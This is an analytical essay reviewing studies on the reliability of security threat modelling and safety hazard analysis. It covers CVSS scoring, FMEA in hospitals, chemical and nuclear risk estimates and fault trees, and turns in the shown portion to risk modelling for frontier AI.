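Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked difficult questions, so agreement on CVSS as a whole may be better. But they left out some questions, such as how much a flaw damages confidentiality, because the answers depend heavily on system details that don't fit in a short description. We can't assume that people agree on those questions. Wunder and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of an older version of CVSS, in which Holm and Afridi found that 38% of the assessments by 384 participants gave a different severity from the US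 National Vulnerability Database.

Years of using CVSS had no detectable effect on how many answers matched the official guidance, although Allodi and colleagues found in 2020 that accuracy rose with work experience. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant arbitrarily chose an answer that would make the formula produce the low score they thought was right.

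### Scoring the same flaw again

The same person may also rate the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants gave a different severity rating than they had the first time.

That figure counts people who changed at least one of their two repeated ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity category. If everyone had a 43% chance of changing each rating, about 68% of people would change at least one, which matches the observed share. The inconsistency therefore seems to be spread across the participants rather than confined to a careless few.

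Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient. The researchers again picked some difficult cases. Two of the four flaws they reused do no damage on their own, such as a web server revealing its version number, and many users doubt whether CVSS should apply to such weaknesses. But participants also changed 44% of their ratings for the Acrobat flaw, an ordinary vulnerability from the official examples.

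These results limit how closely we can expect two analysts to agree. If one person's score changes over nine months with no new information, two people's scores may differ without any real disagreement. In practice, colleagues often review each other's scores, which may remove some of this noise.

### Probability and severity

Many threat models contain ratings of how likely a threat is and how much harm it would do. In *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting* (2017), Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg asked ten researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to rate 105 possible incidents, such as an employee installing free software that secretly copies files. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, was 0.861 for probability and 0.908 for severity.

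These values look high because they describe the average of all ten people's ratings, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. The reliability of one person's ratings, $r$, follows from alpha and the number of raters, $k$:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

With ten raters, this gives a reliability of about 0.38 for probability and 0.50 for severity. An organisation that asks one analyst for the ratings gets this lower reliability.

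People agreed less when they compared incidents in pairs than when they rated each one separately, contrary to what the researchers had hoped. Alpha fell to 0.805 for probability and 0.415 for severity, and the task took almost 16 minutes longer. But each person compared every incident only with the next one on the list, so a fuller set of comparisons might have worked better.

In a second experiment, 14 researchers rated 23 threats to an invented financial company's payment software. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments* (Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, 2018) reports the intraclass correlation for a single rater directly. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between threats. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for threats described in ordinary prose. These figures ignore any tendency of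 one person to give higher ratings throughout.

| Rating | One rater | Average of 14 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Probability | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.46 to 0.85 |

A single person's ratings of probability were almost useless for telling these threats apart, partly because 79% of all ratings fell in the two lowest categories, which covered probabilities of up to 5% a year. When people agree that threats are unlikely, the small differences between their ratings are mostly noise. This would be a particular problem for anyone ranking rare events.

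Breaking each description down into attacker, vulnerability, action and consequences did not improve agreement overall. But the three people who rated their own expertise highest agreed more on severity than the others did when using these structured descriptions. This is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence because there were only three of them and nobody tested their expertise.

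Even analysts who agree on probability and severity may disagree about overall risk. Textbooks usually define risk as probability multiplied by severity. *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents severity and probability* reports that ten people who rated probability, severity and risk did not multiply the first two to reach the third. Adding the probability and severity ratings explained 54% or 38% of the variation in their risk ratings, depending on how the researchers measured risk, and including the product explained only about two percentage points more. It therefore makes sense to ask analysts for probability and severity separately, then calculate the product.

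### Why marking is easier than finding

Agreement was much higher when researchers judged whether other people's threats were correct. The two experts in the newspaper study disagreed on at most ten of the students' 260 threats (under 4%), and eventually accepted 211 as correct. If each expert had accepted that share at random, they would have agreed 69% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.87 or higher.

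The experts had an easier task than the students. Both experts checked the same 260 threats against fixed criteria, while each student team had to think of its own threats. Most importantly, the experts had already decided together which threats in the catalogue applied, and the 4% excludes any disagreements from that stage.

The CVSS users also looked at identical descriptions and often disagreed. Giving people the same items is evidently not enough if they apply different rules. Wunder and colleagues had more success when two of them sorted participants' 311 written comments into categories. The two agreed on a codebook, tried it on 40 comments and discussed their differences before sorting the rest. Kappa was above 0.75 for 11 of the 21 categories and above 0.4 for another seven.

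High agreement between markers therefore means that they applied a shared standard consistently, but another pair of experts might have chosen a different standard. For the smart metering system, the LINDDUN experts' list and the privacy researchers' combined list had an overlap of only 11/35, or 0.31. Two markers could have agreed almost perfectly using either list, but the same student's score could have been very different depending on which list they used.

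## Does threat modelling make real organisations more secure?

Threat modelling probably helps organisations that have never tried it, but the main evidence is a single case study with no comparison group. Most other field research describes how professionals build threat models and what they think of them, but doesn't track security afterwards.

### The New York study

New York City Cyber Command defends the city government's computers. Until 2017 it did not use threat modelling and relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to 25 volunteers, who made up 37% of the agency's staff and had almost 15 years' experience on average (*The Battle for New York*, 2018).

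The Center of Gravity method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The analyst states an objective, lists the assets that support it and picks the one on which all the others depend. They then work out what that asset has to do, what it needs in order to do it, and what could prevent each of those needs from being met. Finally, they identify who or what could exploit each weakness, and write a plan of defences.

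The staff attended a one-hour class, then each applied the method to their own job in an individual session with a researcher. They took 36 minutes and 46 seconds on average.

Two senior leaders of the agency judged the anonymised results together. They accepted 22 of the 25 centres of gravity, all 25 sets of vulnerabilities and 24 of the 25 defence plans. They also rejected a fake entry that the researchers had added as a check, but one fake entry is too few to tell whether they would have noticed subtler mistakes. The researchers counted "somewhat likely" to be accurate as a pass, and 12 of the 25 sets of vulnerabilities got that rating. Because the leaders gave joint ratings, the study could not measure agreement between them. They also judged only what the staff had written down, so the study did not measure what the staff had missed.

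The staff proposed 147 defences. They estimated that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. The agency introduced eight new kinds of defence, and Stevens and colleagues had data on three of them after 120 days.

| New defence | Result over 120 days | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had monitored | 541 intrusion attempts, 194 of them of critical or high severity | How many would have succeeded |
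| A second login step for 80 accounts | Attackers failed at this step on five privileged accounts | What they would have done once inside |
| A 24-hour bug bounty, which invited outsiders to look for flaws | 17 researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server | Whether an attacker would have found them |

The five accounts are the most convincing result, because attackers who reached the second step presumably already had the right passwords. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The agency's lead engineer for the sensors said all of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have. Nobody was counting attacks on those computers before, so there is also no earlier figure to compare them with.

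### What the New York study cannot show

Without a control group, we don't know what the agency would have done anyway. Most of the new defences were standard advice. Stevens and colleagues reasonably point out that the agency had followed the applicable standards without adopting these defences. But an outside expert who spent an hour asking about weak points might have produced much the same list without any particular method. Managers also took an unusual interest in the results. Within a week, staff had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods. A fairer test would include a second group with the same hour and the same board, but no threat-modelling method.

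The study tested only one method, so it gives no reason to prefer Center of Gravity to STRIDE or anything else.

A more basic limitation is that the outcome data came only from defences the staff had thought of. An attack by a route nobody had listed would not have appeared in these figures. An organisation that found and defended against one threat in ten could report the same kind of success as one that did so for nine in ten.

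*There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a classroom study in which Fulton and colleagues asked 14 student teams to build a secure hub for internet-connected devices. They found that thorough design and threat modelling were associated with fewer vulnerabilities in the code. This is encouraging, but careful teams may simply be better at both threat modelling and programming.

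### What two expert teams missed

When two teams analyse the same system, each can find some of what the other missed. To compare STRIDE with eSTRIDE, Tuma and colleagues gave seven automotive experts the design of a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. Three of them worked as a team using STRIDE and the other four as a team using eSTRIDE. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

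| Priority of correct threats | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The teams found 19 different threats between them, and both found six of these, an overlap of 0.32. The STRIDE team missed four of the eight high-priority threats, and both teams may have missed others. For some of those four, the STRIDE team had looked in the right place but found no way to attack, writing in one note, "Repudiation is not a problem."

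The STRIDE team also listed 15 threats that were too vague to assess. For example, it wrote that the phone could be hacked but never discussed how. The eSTRIDE team usually worked out a realistic attack before writing down a threat.

These results are only weak evidence that eSTRIDE is the better method. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, some of the researchers had invented the method, and one team per method is too few to distinguish the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Even so, a team of experienced professionals missed at least four important threats and finished about an hour early.

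### When is a threat model finished?

The Dutch organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied generally had no strict criteria for when to stop threat modelling. Sessions usually ended when no new threats came up or when the team had covered every element of the system. But a team can run out of ideas before it has found every threat. The two LINDDUN experts stopped at 22 privacy threats, and three outsiders then found another 13. Covering every element depends on having an accurate diagram, and one interviewee said the documentation they received was almost never up to date.

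Thompson and colleagues watched 12 security experts who work for or with makers of medical devices. Each expert analysed two of three invented devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer), spending up to 30 minutes on each. None checked the threat model for holes. When they considered whether they had done enough, they discussed which risks they would have to leave to hospitals, patients or suppliers, and which defences mattered most for safety.

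This is worrying because regulators require threat modelling for such devices, so these experts should be among the best prepared in any industry. The US regulator also asks manufacturers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, but only two of the 12 experts mentioned such attacks. One pointed out that an attacker who got into an insulin pump manufacturer's cloud storage could affect every user. However, the experts were working alone on unfamiliar designs, and might check their work more carefully with colleagues and more time.

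Open-source developers are even less formal. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical* and found that almost all considered threats only as they came to mind. About half were confident this was enough, although they knew it might miss some threats. When asked who decides that a project has met its security goals, some said its users do, and others said nobody does.

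In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 interviewees agreed that threat modelling is widely used and eight disagreed. Companies' threat modelling was often lightweight, and the five interviewees who mentioned more formal methods worked in regulated fields such as cars and medicine.

### Does anyone measure quality?

None of these studies describes an organisation that routinely measures how complete its threat models are. One of Verreydt and colleagues' interviewees called the benefit of threat modelling "an article of faith". Another guessed that development teams could manage on their own except for the "last 5%" that security experts see. That guess is hard to reconcile with the low recall in laboratory studies.

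Researchers also lack an agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model, according to *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which describes a planned tool for analysing applications built on language models. The tool's developers intended to create a benchmark first, by collecting measures from earlier research and testing them with security specialists.

One Dutch interviewee suggested using penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, to look for problems that the threat model had missed. This is a good idea, but testers who plan their tests from the threat model, a practice another interviewee praised, may miss the same problems. They would provide a better check if they planned their attack before seeing the threat model.

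It is much easier to ask people what they think of a method. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports how practitioners at a small or medium-sized company rated three methods for a system that uses generative AI. One method scored lower on effectiveness, possibly because it focused partly on threats to AI models, which the company bought from outside suppliers. Ratings like these help a company choose a method that suits its work, but raters can't take account of threats they never noticed.

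### Useful without being complete

A threat model is useful if it leads people to make better decisions, which it can do even if it omits many threats. In New York, 23 of the 25 participants found threat modelling useful for their daily work, but only 12 said it had revealed something they had never considered, so at least 11 valued it for other reasons. Ten participants said it helped them set priorities. The two who did not find it useful had both nonetheless discovered vulnerabilities that were new to them.

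A complete threat model can also be useless if nobody acts on it. Verreydt and colleagues found that follow-up was mostly ad hoc and depended on the team and the product owner, who sets the priorities. Penetration testers often found problems that a team already knew about but hadn't fixed. New York's board of urgent priorities may therefore have helped as much as the method did.

The Dutch interviewees reported some successes, including one case in which threat modelling before the purchase of a system later prevented a ransomware attack. But most of the interviewees were advocates of threat modelling, and the study included no organisation that had tried it and given up.

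Usefulness and completeness can also conflict. A month after the training, the New York staff rated their ability to deal with threats 26% higher than before. That confidence helps if it leads them to act, but does harm if they stop looking for threats. One of the open-source developers had seen people use security frameworks "to fool themselves into thinking they're secure".

### Are quick methods good enough?

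*Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2022) argues that researchers undervalue quick methods because they compare them with thorough ones. Many organisations do no security analysis, so the realistic alternative to a quick method is often no analysis. People also settle for "good enough", and are more likely to agree to an hour of work than to several days of it.

One of his examples is Elevation of Privilege, a card game he designed. Each card suggests a type of attack, and the players look for it in a diagram of their system. A game takes about an hour. In another example, Security Fictions, one person plays an enemy of the system and an engineer plays an insider who helps that enemy. This takes between 15 minutes and an hour.

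Shostack suggests that such methods work because many problems are "light flaws", which people can find with little knowledge of security or of the system. If non-specialists deal with these, experts can concentrate on the rest. He offers this as a thought experiment and has no data on how common light flaws are. But his account fits the New York study, in which people with no experience of threat modelling took under 37 minutes on average to come up with basic improvements that a large agency had failed to make.

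He also considers the objection that bad security work will drive out good, and replies that cheap clothes don't stop people from buying designer ones. The analogy is weak because shoppers can see what they are getting, whereas a team can't see which threats are missing from its list. A team that wrongly believes it has finished has no reason to do a more thorough analysis.

Shostack leaves the impact of the results out of his criteria for judging methods, arguing that usefulness depends on context. He does note that a software failure may spoil a game or, in a medical device, kill many people. To see how much impact matters, suppose that two organisations each face 20 threats, and that each threat has a 10% chance of happening this year. Every threat would cost the first organisation $10,000. The second faces 19 threats that would cost $10,000 each and one that would cost $100 million. In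 a quick session, each organisation finds and fixes 12 of its $10,000 threats.

| | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the session | $20,000 | $10,019,000 |
| Expected loss after the session | $8,000 | $10,007,000 |
| Reduction | 60% | 0.1% |

The session was cheap and may have been worthwhile for both organisations, but the second is hardly any safer. This result depends on the session having missed the $100 million threat. If a quick method had a 60% chance of finding each threat, whatever its size, it would reduce the expected loss by 60% on average at both organisations. It therefore matters whether quick methods tend to miss the worst threats.

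Quick methods may miss the most serious threats. Shostack himself says they work best on flaws that take little expertise to find, and a catastrophic attack may require an unusual combination of knowledge. In their half-hour sessions, few of the medical device experts thought of harm to many patients, and the faster of the two automotive teams missed half of the high-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team's results suggest that people who are short of time should start with the assets whose loss would do the most harm.

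An organisation can learn from threats it missed. One large open-source project has a security checklist based on a threat model, and its developers often consider updating the list when somebody reports a vulnerability. Learning this way works well if someone notices each miss and the damage is limited. It offers little protection against a threat that would do irreparable harm the first time.

An organisation may not know which of these situations it is in. Some of the developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed didn't think about security until other people started using their software. That is sensible for a hobby project, but other programmers may build the project into their own products, where a flaw can affect millions of people. Developers of frontier AI face both situations with the same product. A quick threat model may be enough to find common kinds of misuse that they can correct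 after release, but it is poor evidence that an AI model can't help someone cause mass deaths.

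## What did safety engineers find when they tested hazard analyses?

When safety engineers tested their own methods, they found many of the problems that security researchers later found in threat modelling. Teams that analysed the same system listed different dangers, and their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by a factor of up to 25,000.

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to identify possible accidents and failures, much as threat modelling is used to identify possible attacks. Hazard analysis is somewhat easier to test, because a worn valve doesn't change its behaviour when engineers discover it, as an attacker might. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) both propose borrowing techniques from safety engineering, so the results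 are also relevant to frontier AI.

### Two teams, one hospital process

Hospitals adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from the aerospace and car industries. A team of people from different professions maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to notice, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

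In 2009, two teams at different hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 of the 83 different failures (20%) were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they ranked them in a different order.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports that the two teams thought of different ways for the process to go wrong, even though their diagrams divided it into similar main steps. Those steps also matched what one of the researchers saw when she followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, so the diagrams do not explain the difference.

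Some of the instability in the rankings comes from the arithmetic. The scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of three scores has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192 points, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the first total rises to 256 and the second only to 216. Colleagues who differ by one point on one scale can therefore set quite different priorities.

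### Two methods in one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a health care version of FMEA with the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. SWIFT is quicker than FMEA, and in it facilitators go through a process and ask what would happen if each step went wrong.

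A separate group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer used each technique. None of them had used such methods before. The groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service, but the SWIFT group had two hours and the FMEA group had six, including lunch.

The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it thought needed further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including the risk that staff record the wrong dose. Yet all five members of the SWIFT group believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

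As in the comparison of STRIDE with eSTRIDE, one group per technique is too few to isolate the technique's effect. But if a partial match counts as half a match, the lists overlapped by about 0.21, almost the same as the lists from the two hospital teams that both used FMEA. Changing the people may therefore alter the list about as much as changing both the people and the method, although the two studies covered different processes.

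The overlap also depends on what counts as the same risk. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was only 0.48 (kappa), and they had to add a category for partial matches before they could agree.

Potts and colleagues then used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed. The technique, capture–recapture, comes from biologists who count animals by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ risks, of which $m$ are the same, the total is roughly

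$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

For these two groups, the estimate is 61 × 72 / 23, or about 190 risks. Together they found about 110 different risks, so both would have missed about 80. The estimate is rough. The slightly refined formula that Potts and colleagues used gives almost 260 risks if only full matches count, and 150 if partial matches count in full.

Capture–recapture assumes that the searches are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find. But some risks are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The shared diagram was a bigger problem because it showed only the parts of the service that the clinic controlled. Earlier incident investigations and staff interviews had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arise when patients move between services. Communication with family doctors, a key problem in those investigations,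 was largely missing from both lists. As with the first Fabrikam diagram, everyone worked from the same incomplete diagram, and no formula based on the overlap could have revealed what it left out.

A method's structure can even lead a team to drop a risk it has noticed. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group left the topic off its final list because it didn't fit the procedure.

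Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results with other evidence. Researchers in other parts of medicine rarely do this. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one technique.

### Checking the list against incidents

To test validity as well as agreement, Shebl and colleagues checked the antibiotic analyses against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. They found 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had listed failures of the same type for 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, where a patient didn't get the drug. Staff reported this failure more often than any other, but it wasn't among the 83 different failures the two teams had listed.

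The 59% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 22 incidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 77%. The incidents are also not a random sample. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records.

Under-reporting makes it particularly hard to test the teams' probabilities. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have exaggerated, but the few reports in the database are compatible with their estimates. A failure that happens every month happens 36 times in three years, and if staff report 6% of cases, only about two reports will reach the database.

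The omitted doses are much stronger evidence, because seven reports are enough to prove that the lists had a gap, however many other incidents went unreported. But a list that covered all 22 incidents could still have omitted many failures that nobody had reported or that hadn't happened yet.

Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to comment on the analyses. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One noticed that the teams had overlooked important failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age.

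### Seven teams and an ammonia store

The largest test of this kind took place in the chemical industry. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams from European regulators, consultancies, universities and research institutes analysed the same ammonia store. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, and pipes and loading arms connecting them to ships, trucks and a fertiliser plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results.

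The teams did better than the hospital staff at finding hazards. Their lists differed a lot in detail, but all seven included the most important accidents. One likely reason is that an ammonia store can fail disastrously in only a few basic ways, which the industry knows well. A tank, pipe or loading arm has to break and release the gas. Several teams also worked from checklists or national standards.

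Their numbers were another matter. Six of the teams calculated how often each of a shared set of accidents would happen.

| Accident | Lowest and highest estimates (chance per year) | Highest divided by lowest | The same ratio after the teams shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
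| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 600 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 77,000 | 26 | 29 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe was over its length and how often it was used, rather than its risk. The teams' assumptions ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and from 20 hours a year to all year round. The project allowed only one site visit, and a longer conversation with the plant's staff would presumably have settled both questions. Once every team assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the highest estimate was only six times the lowest.

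Other differences remained. Some teams took their failure rates from different handbooks, some took different numbers from the same handbook, and only some adjusted the rates for vibration and corrosion. Lauridsen and colleagues estimated that the teams still disagreed by a factor of 10 to 100 for most accidents. But the range for the truck's tank widened, because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold in the second round.

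The arm that unloads trucks is the most instructive case. One team's estimate of its failure rate was hundreds of times higher than anyone else's. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this team had considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could drive off too soon, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect it badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of the total. Without this team, the highest estimate would have been about 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

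The estimate can't be dismissed just because it is an outlier. Trucks do drive off while still attached to hoses, and a team that leaves out a cause for lack of data has in effect given it a probability of zero. The comparison can't show whether the outlying team guessed badly or was the only one to include the main danger.

The teams also meant different things by the same words. For some, a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant that all the ammonia escaped at once. For others, it meant that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and for one, that 40% of the roof gave way. In other cases the science was unsettled. If a ship's tank spilled ammonia onto the water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of how far away the gas could still kill people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres.

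The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. A company that only wanted to know what to fix first could have used these rankings despite the large differences in the numbers.

The seventh team almost reversed the order. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of calculating frequencies. On this basis, the rupture of a truck's tank was among the most likely accidents and the failure of the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that the number of barriers is not very informative unless somebody also judges how good each one is. The other six teams may have agreed partly because they shared a common approach.

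Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A decision maker who saw only one analysis, with its margin of error, would have been far too confident in it.

### What people overlook in a finished diagram

Reviewers usually start from the finished analysis. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, first published in 1978, that shows how misleading this can be. They gave students a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes.

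The full tree had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. These students should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

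Students mostly didn't notice when branches were missing from a fault tree. Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled, to roughly 16%. Students assigned about four fifths of the missing share to the remaining branches, which made those branches look more important than they were.

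The instructions had told the students that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, so such a warning is not enough. In a repeat of the experiment, professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In another experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start.

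*WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the effect. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The results pointed towards the first explanation, that causes come to mind less easily when the diagram doesn't mention them.

A reviewer signing off a threat model may find every branch of a neat diagram convincing and conclude that it is complete, even if half of the causes are missing. An incomplete diagram can also make the overall danger look smaller, which gives the reviewer less reason to look for missing causes. Like penetration testers, reviewers could do their own search before they open the document. The experiment didn't test that remedy, and it measured how people divided up percentages, not whether they could name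 a missing branch when asked. But the mechanics knew that ignitions fail, and their estimates reflected little of that knowledge.

### Nuclear power and its operating record

The nuclear industry has had the best opportunity to compare calculated accident frequencies with experience. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees and related diagrams to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Slovic and colleagues report that three years later a review group, the Lewis Committee, praised the study's methods but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated". The committee's reasons included inadequate data and poor statistics, but it couldn't say how much the error bands were understated.

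In 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. By then, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a core melt by that date. This suggests the estimate was too low, although one accident can't prove it. The study was better at identifying dangers. It had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, both of which played a part in the accident.

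Even decades of operation leave the accident rate uncertain. The world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as three accidents, the average is one in about 4,800 reactor-years. But three accidents are statistically compatible with any rate between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 23,000 reactor-years, a range that barely includes the 1975 estimate. The comparison is also loose, because that estimate was for American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was very different.

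The count depends on whether meltdowns with a shared cause are treated as independent. Counting the three cores that melted at Fukushima separately gives five melted cores in total, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. But all three melted because the same flood cut off power and cooling to several reactors at once. An analyst who multiplied the small chances of each backup failing separately would have got a reassuringly low probability and missed that one flood could disable them all.

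Because meltdowns are so rare, nuclear regulators also study precursors, which are events such as a failed pump or a stuck valve that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. There are enough of these to check individual branches of a fault tree against experience, even when nobody can check the overall estimate of how likely core damage is.

Precursors help less with scenarios that are missing from the tree. Lauridsen and colleagues thought analysts could describe this uncertainty but hardly quantify it. The US regulator's guidance separates scenarios that analysts knowingly left out from those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can deal with a known omission by extending the calculation, showing that even a pessimistic estimate would make little difference, or restricting the decision so that it doesn't depend on the missing part. For unknown scenarios, the regulator relies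 on safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same analysis being right.

Touzet and colleagues found a similar compromise in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors, which all combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A fixed requirement can protect against a cause that nobody listed. For example, a containment building holds back radioactive material regardless of what made the core melt.

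### What made these tests possible

Seven teams could analyse the same ammonia store because its design didn't change while they worked. Hospitals are less stable, and Shebl and colleagues warn that the results of an FMEA soon go out of date as guidelines and equipment change and junior doctors move to other hospitals. If a new type of incident occurs after the process has changed, the team may have overlooked the danger, or it may not have existed when they did the analysis.

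Comparing a hazard analysis with incident records also requires a system that runs often enough to fail. Hospital staff give antibiotics every day, so even a poor reporting system produced 22 useful incidents in three years. A single ammonia store can't be tested this way. If a type of accident hasn't happened in $n$ years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about $3/n$. Thirty years without a broken pipe therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10 per year, which is compatible with both 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 50 million.

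Engineers can partly overcome this by pooling records from many similar systems. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, a rate engineers know only because people have built so many dams. At the time, designers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. Pooled records are useful only if the systems are alike, and the ASSURANCE teams disagreed about whether they were when choosing failure rates for a particular pipe.

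Finally, somebody has to record the failures. Car mechanics see why each engine wouldn't start, but hospital staff don't report most errors, and the ones they do report may not be typical.

Engineers can compare the lists of two independent teams without years of operation or any accidents, as long as they have a description of the system that both teams can use. They can therefore measure how far analysts disagree about a system before it is switched on, while testing the predicted accident rates may take decades.

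## What do threat models for frontier AI contain?

Threat models for frontier AI usually name a source of danger, a catastrophe it could cause, and the abilities an AI model would need to contribute. Few spell out every step from the source to the catastrophe, and fewer still include the kind of numbers that the seven teams calculated for the ammonia store.

### From a scenario to a risk model

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to the harm, and risk estimation, which assesses how likely and how severe the harm would be.

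A scenario can be a single sentence, such as "Criminals use an AI model to help them lock a hospital's computers with ransomware and demand payment." A list of such scenarios shows what a developer is worried about, but not where a safeguard would help.

A pathway breaks the scenario into ordered steps. The criminals get into the hospital's network, spread to the important machines before anyone notices, encrypt the data and disable the backups, and cause costly disruption before the hospital recovers.

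A risk model adds estimates to the pathways:

$$\text{expected yearly cost} = \text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{cost per success}$$

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of each success | $5 million | $5 million |
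| Expected cost per year | $15 million | $45 million |

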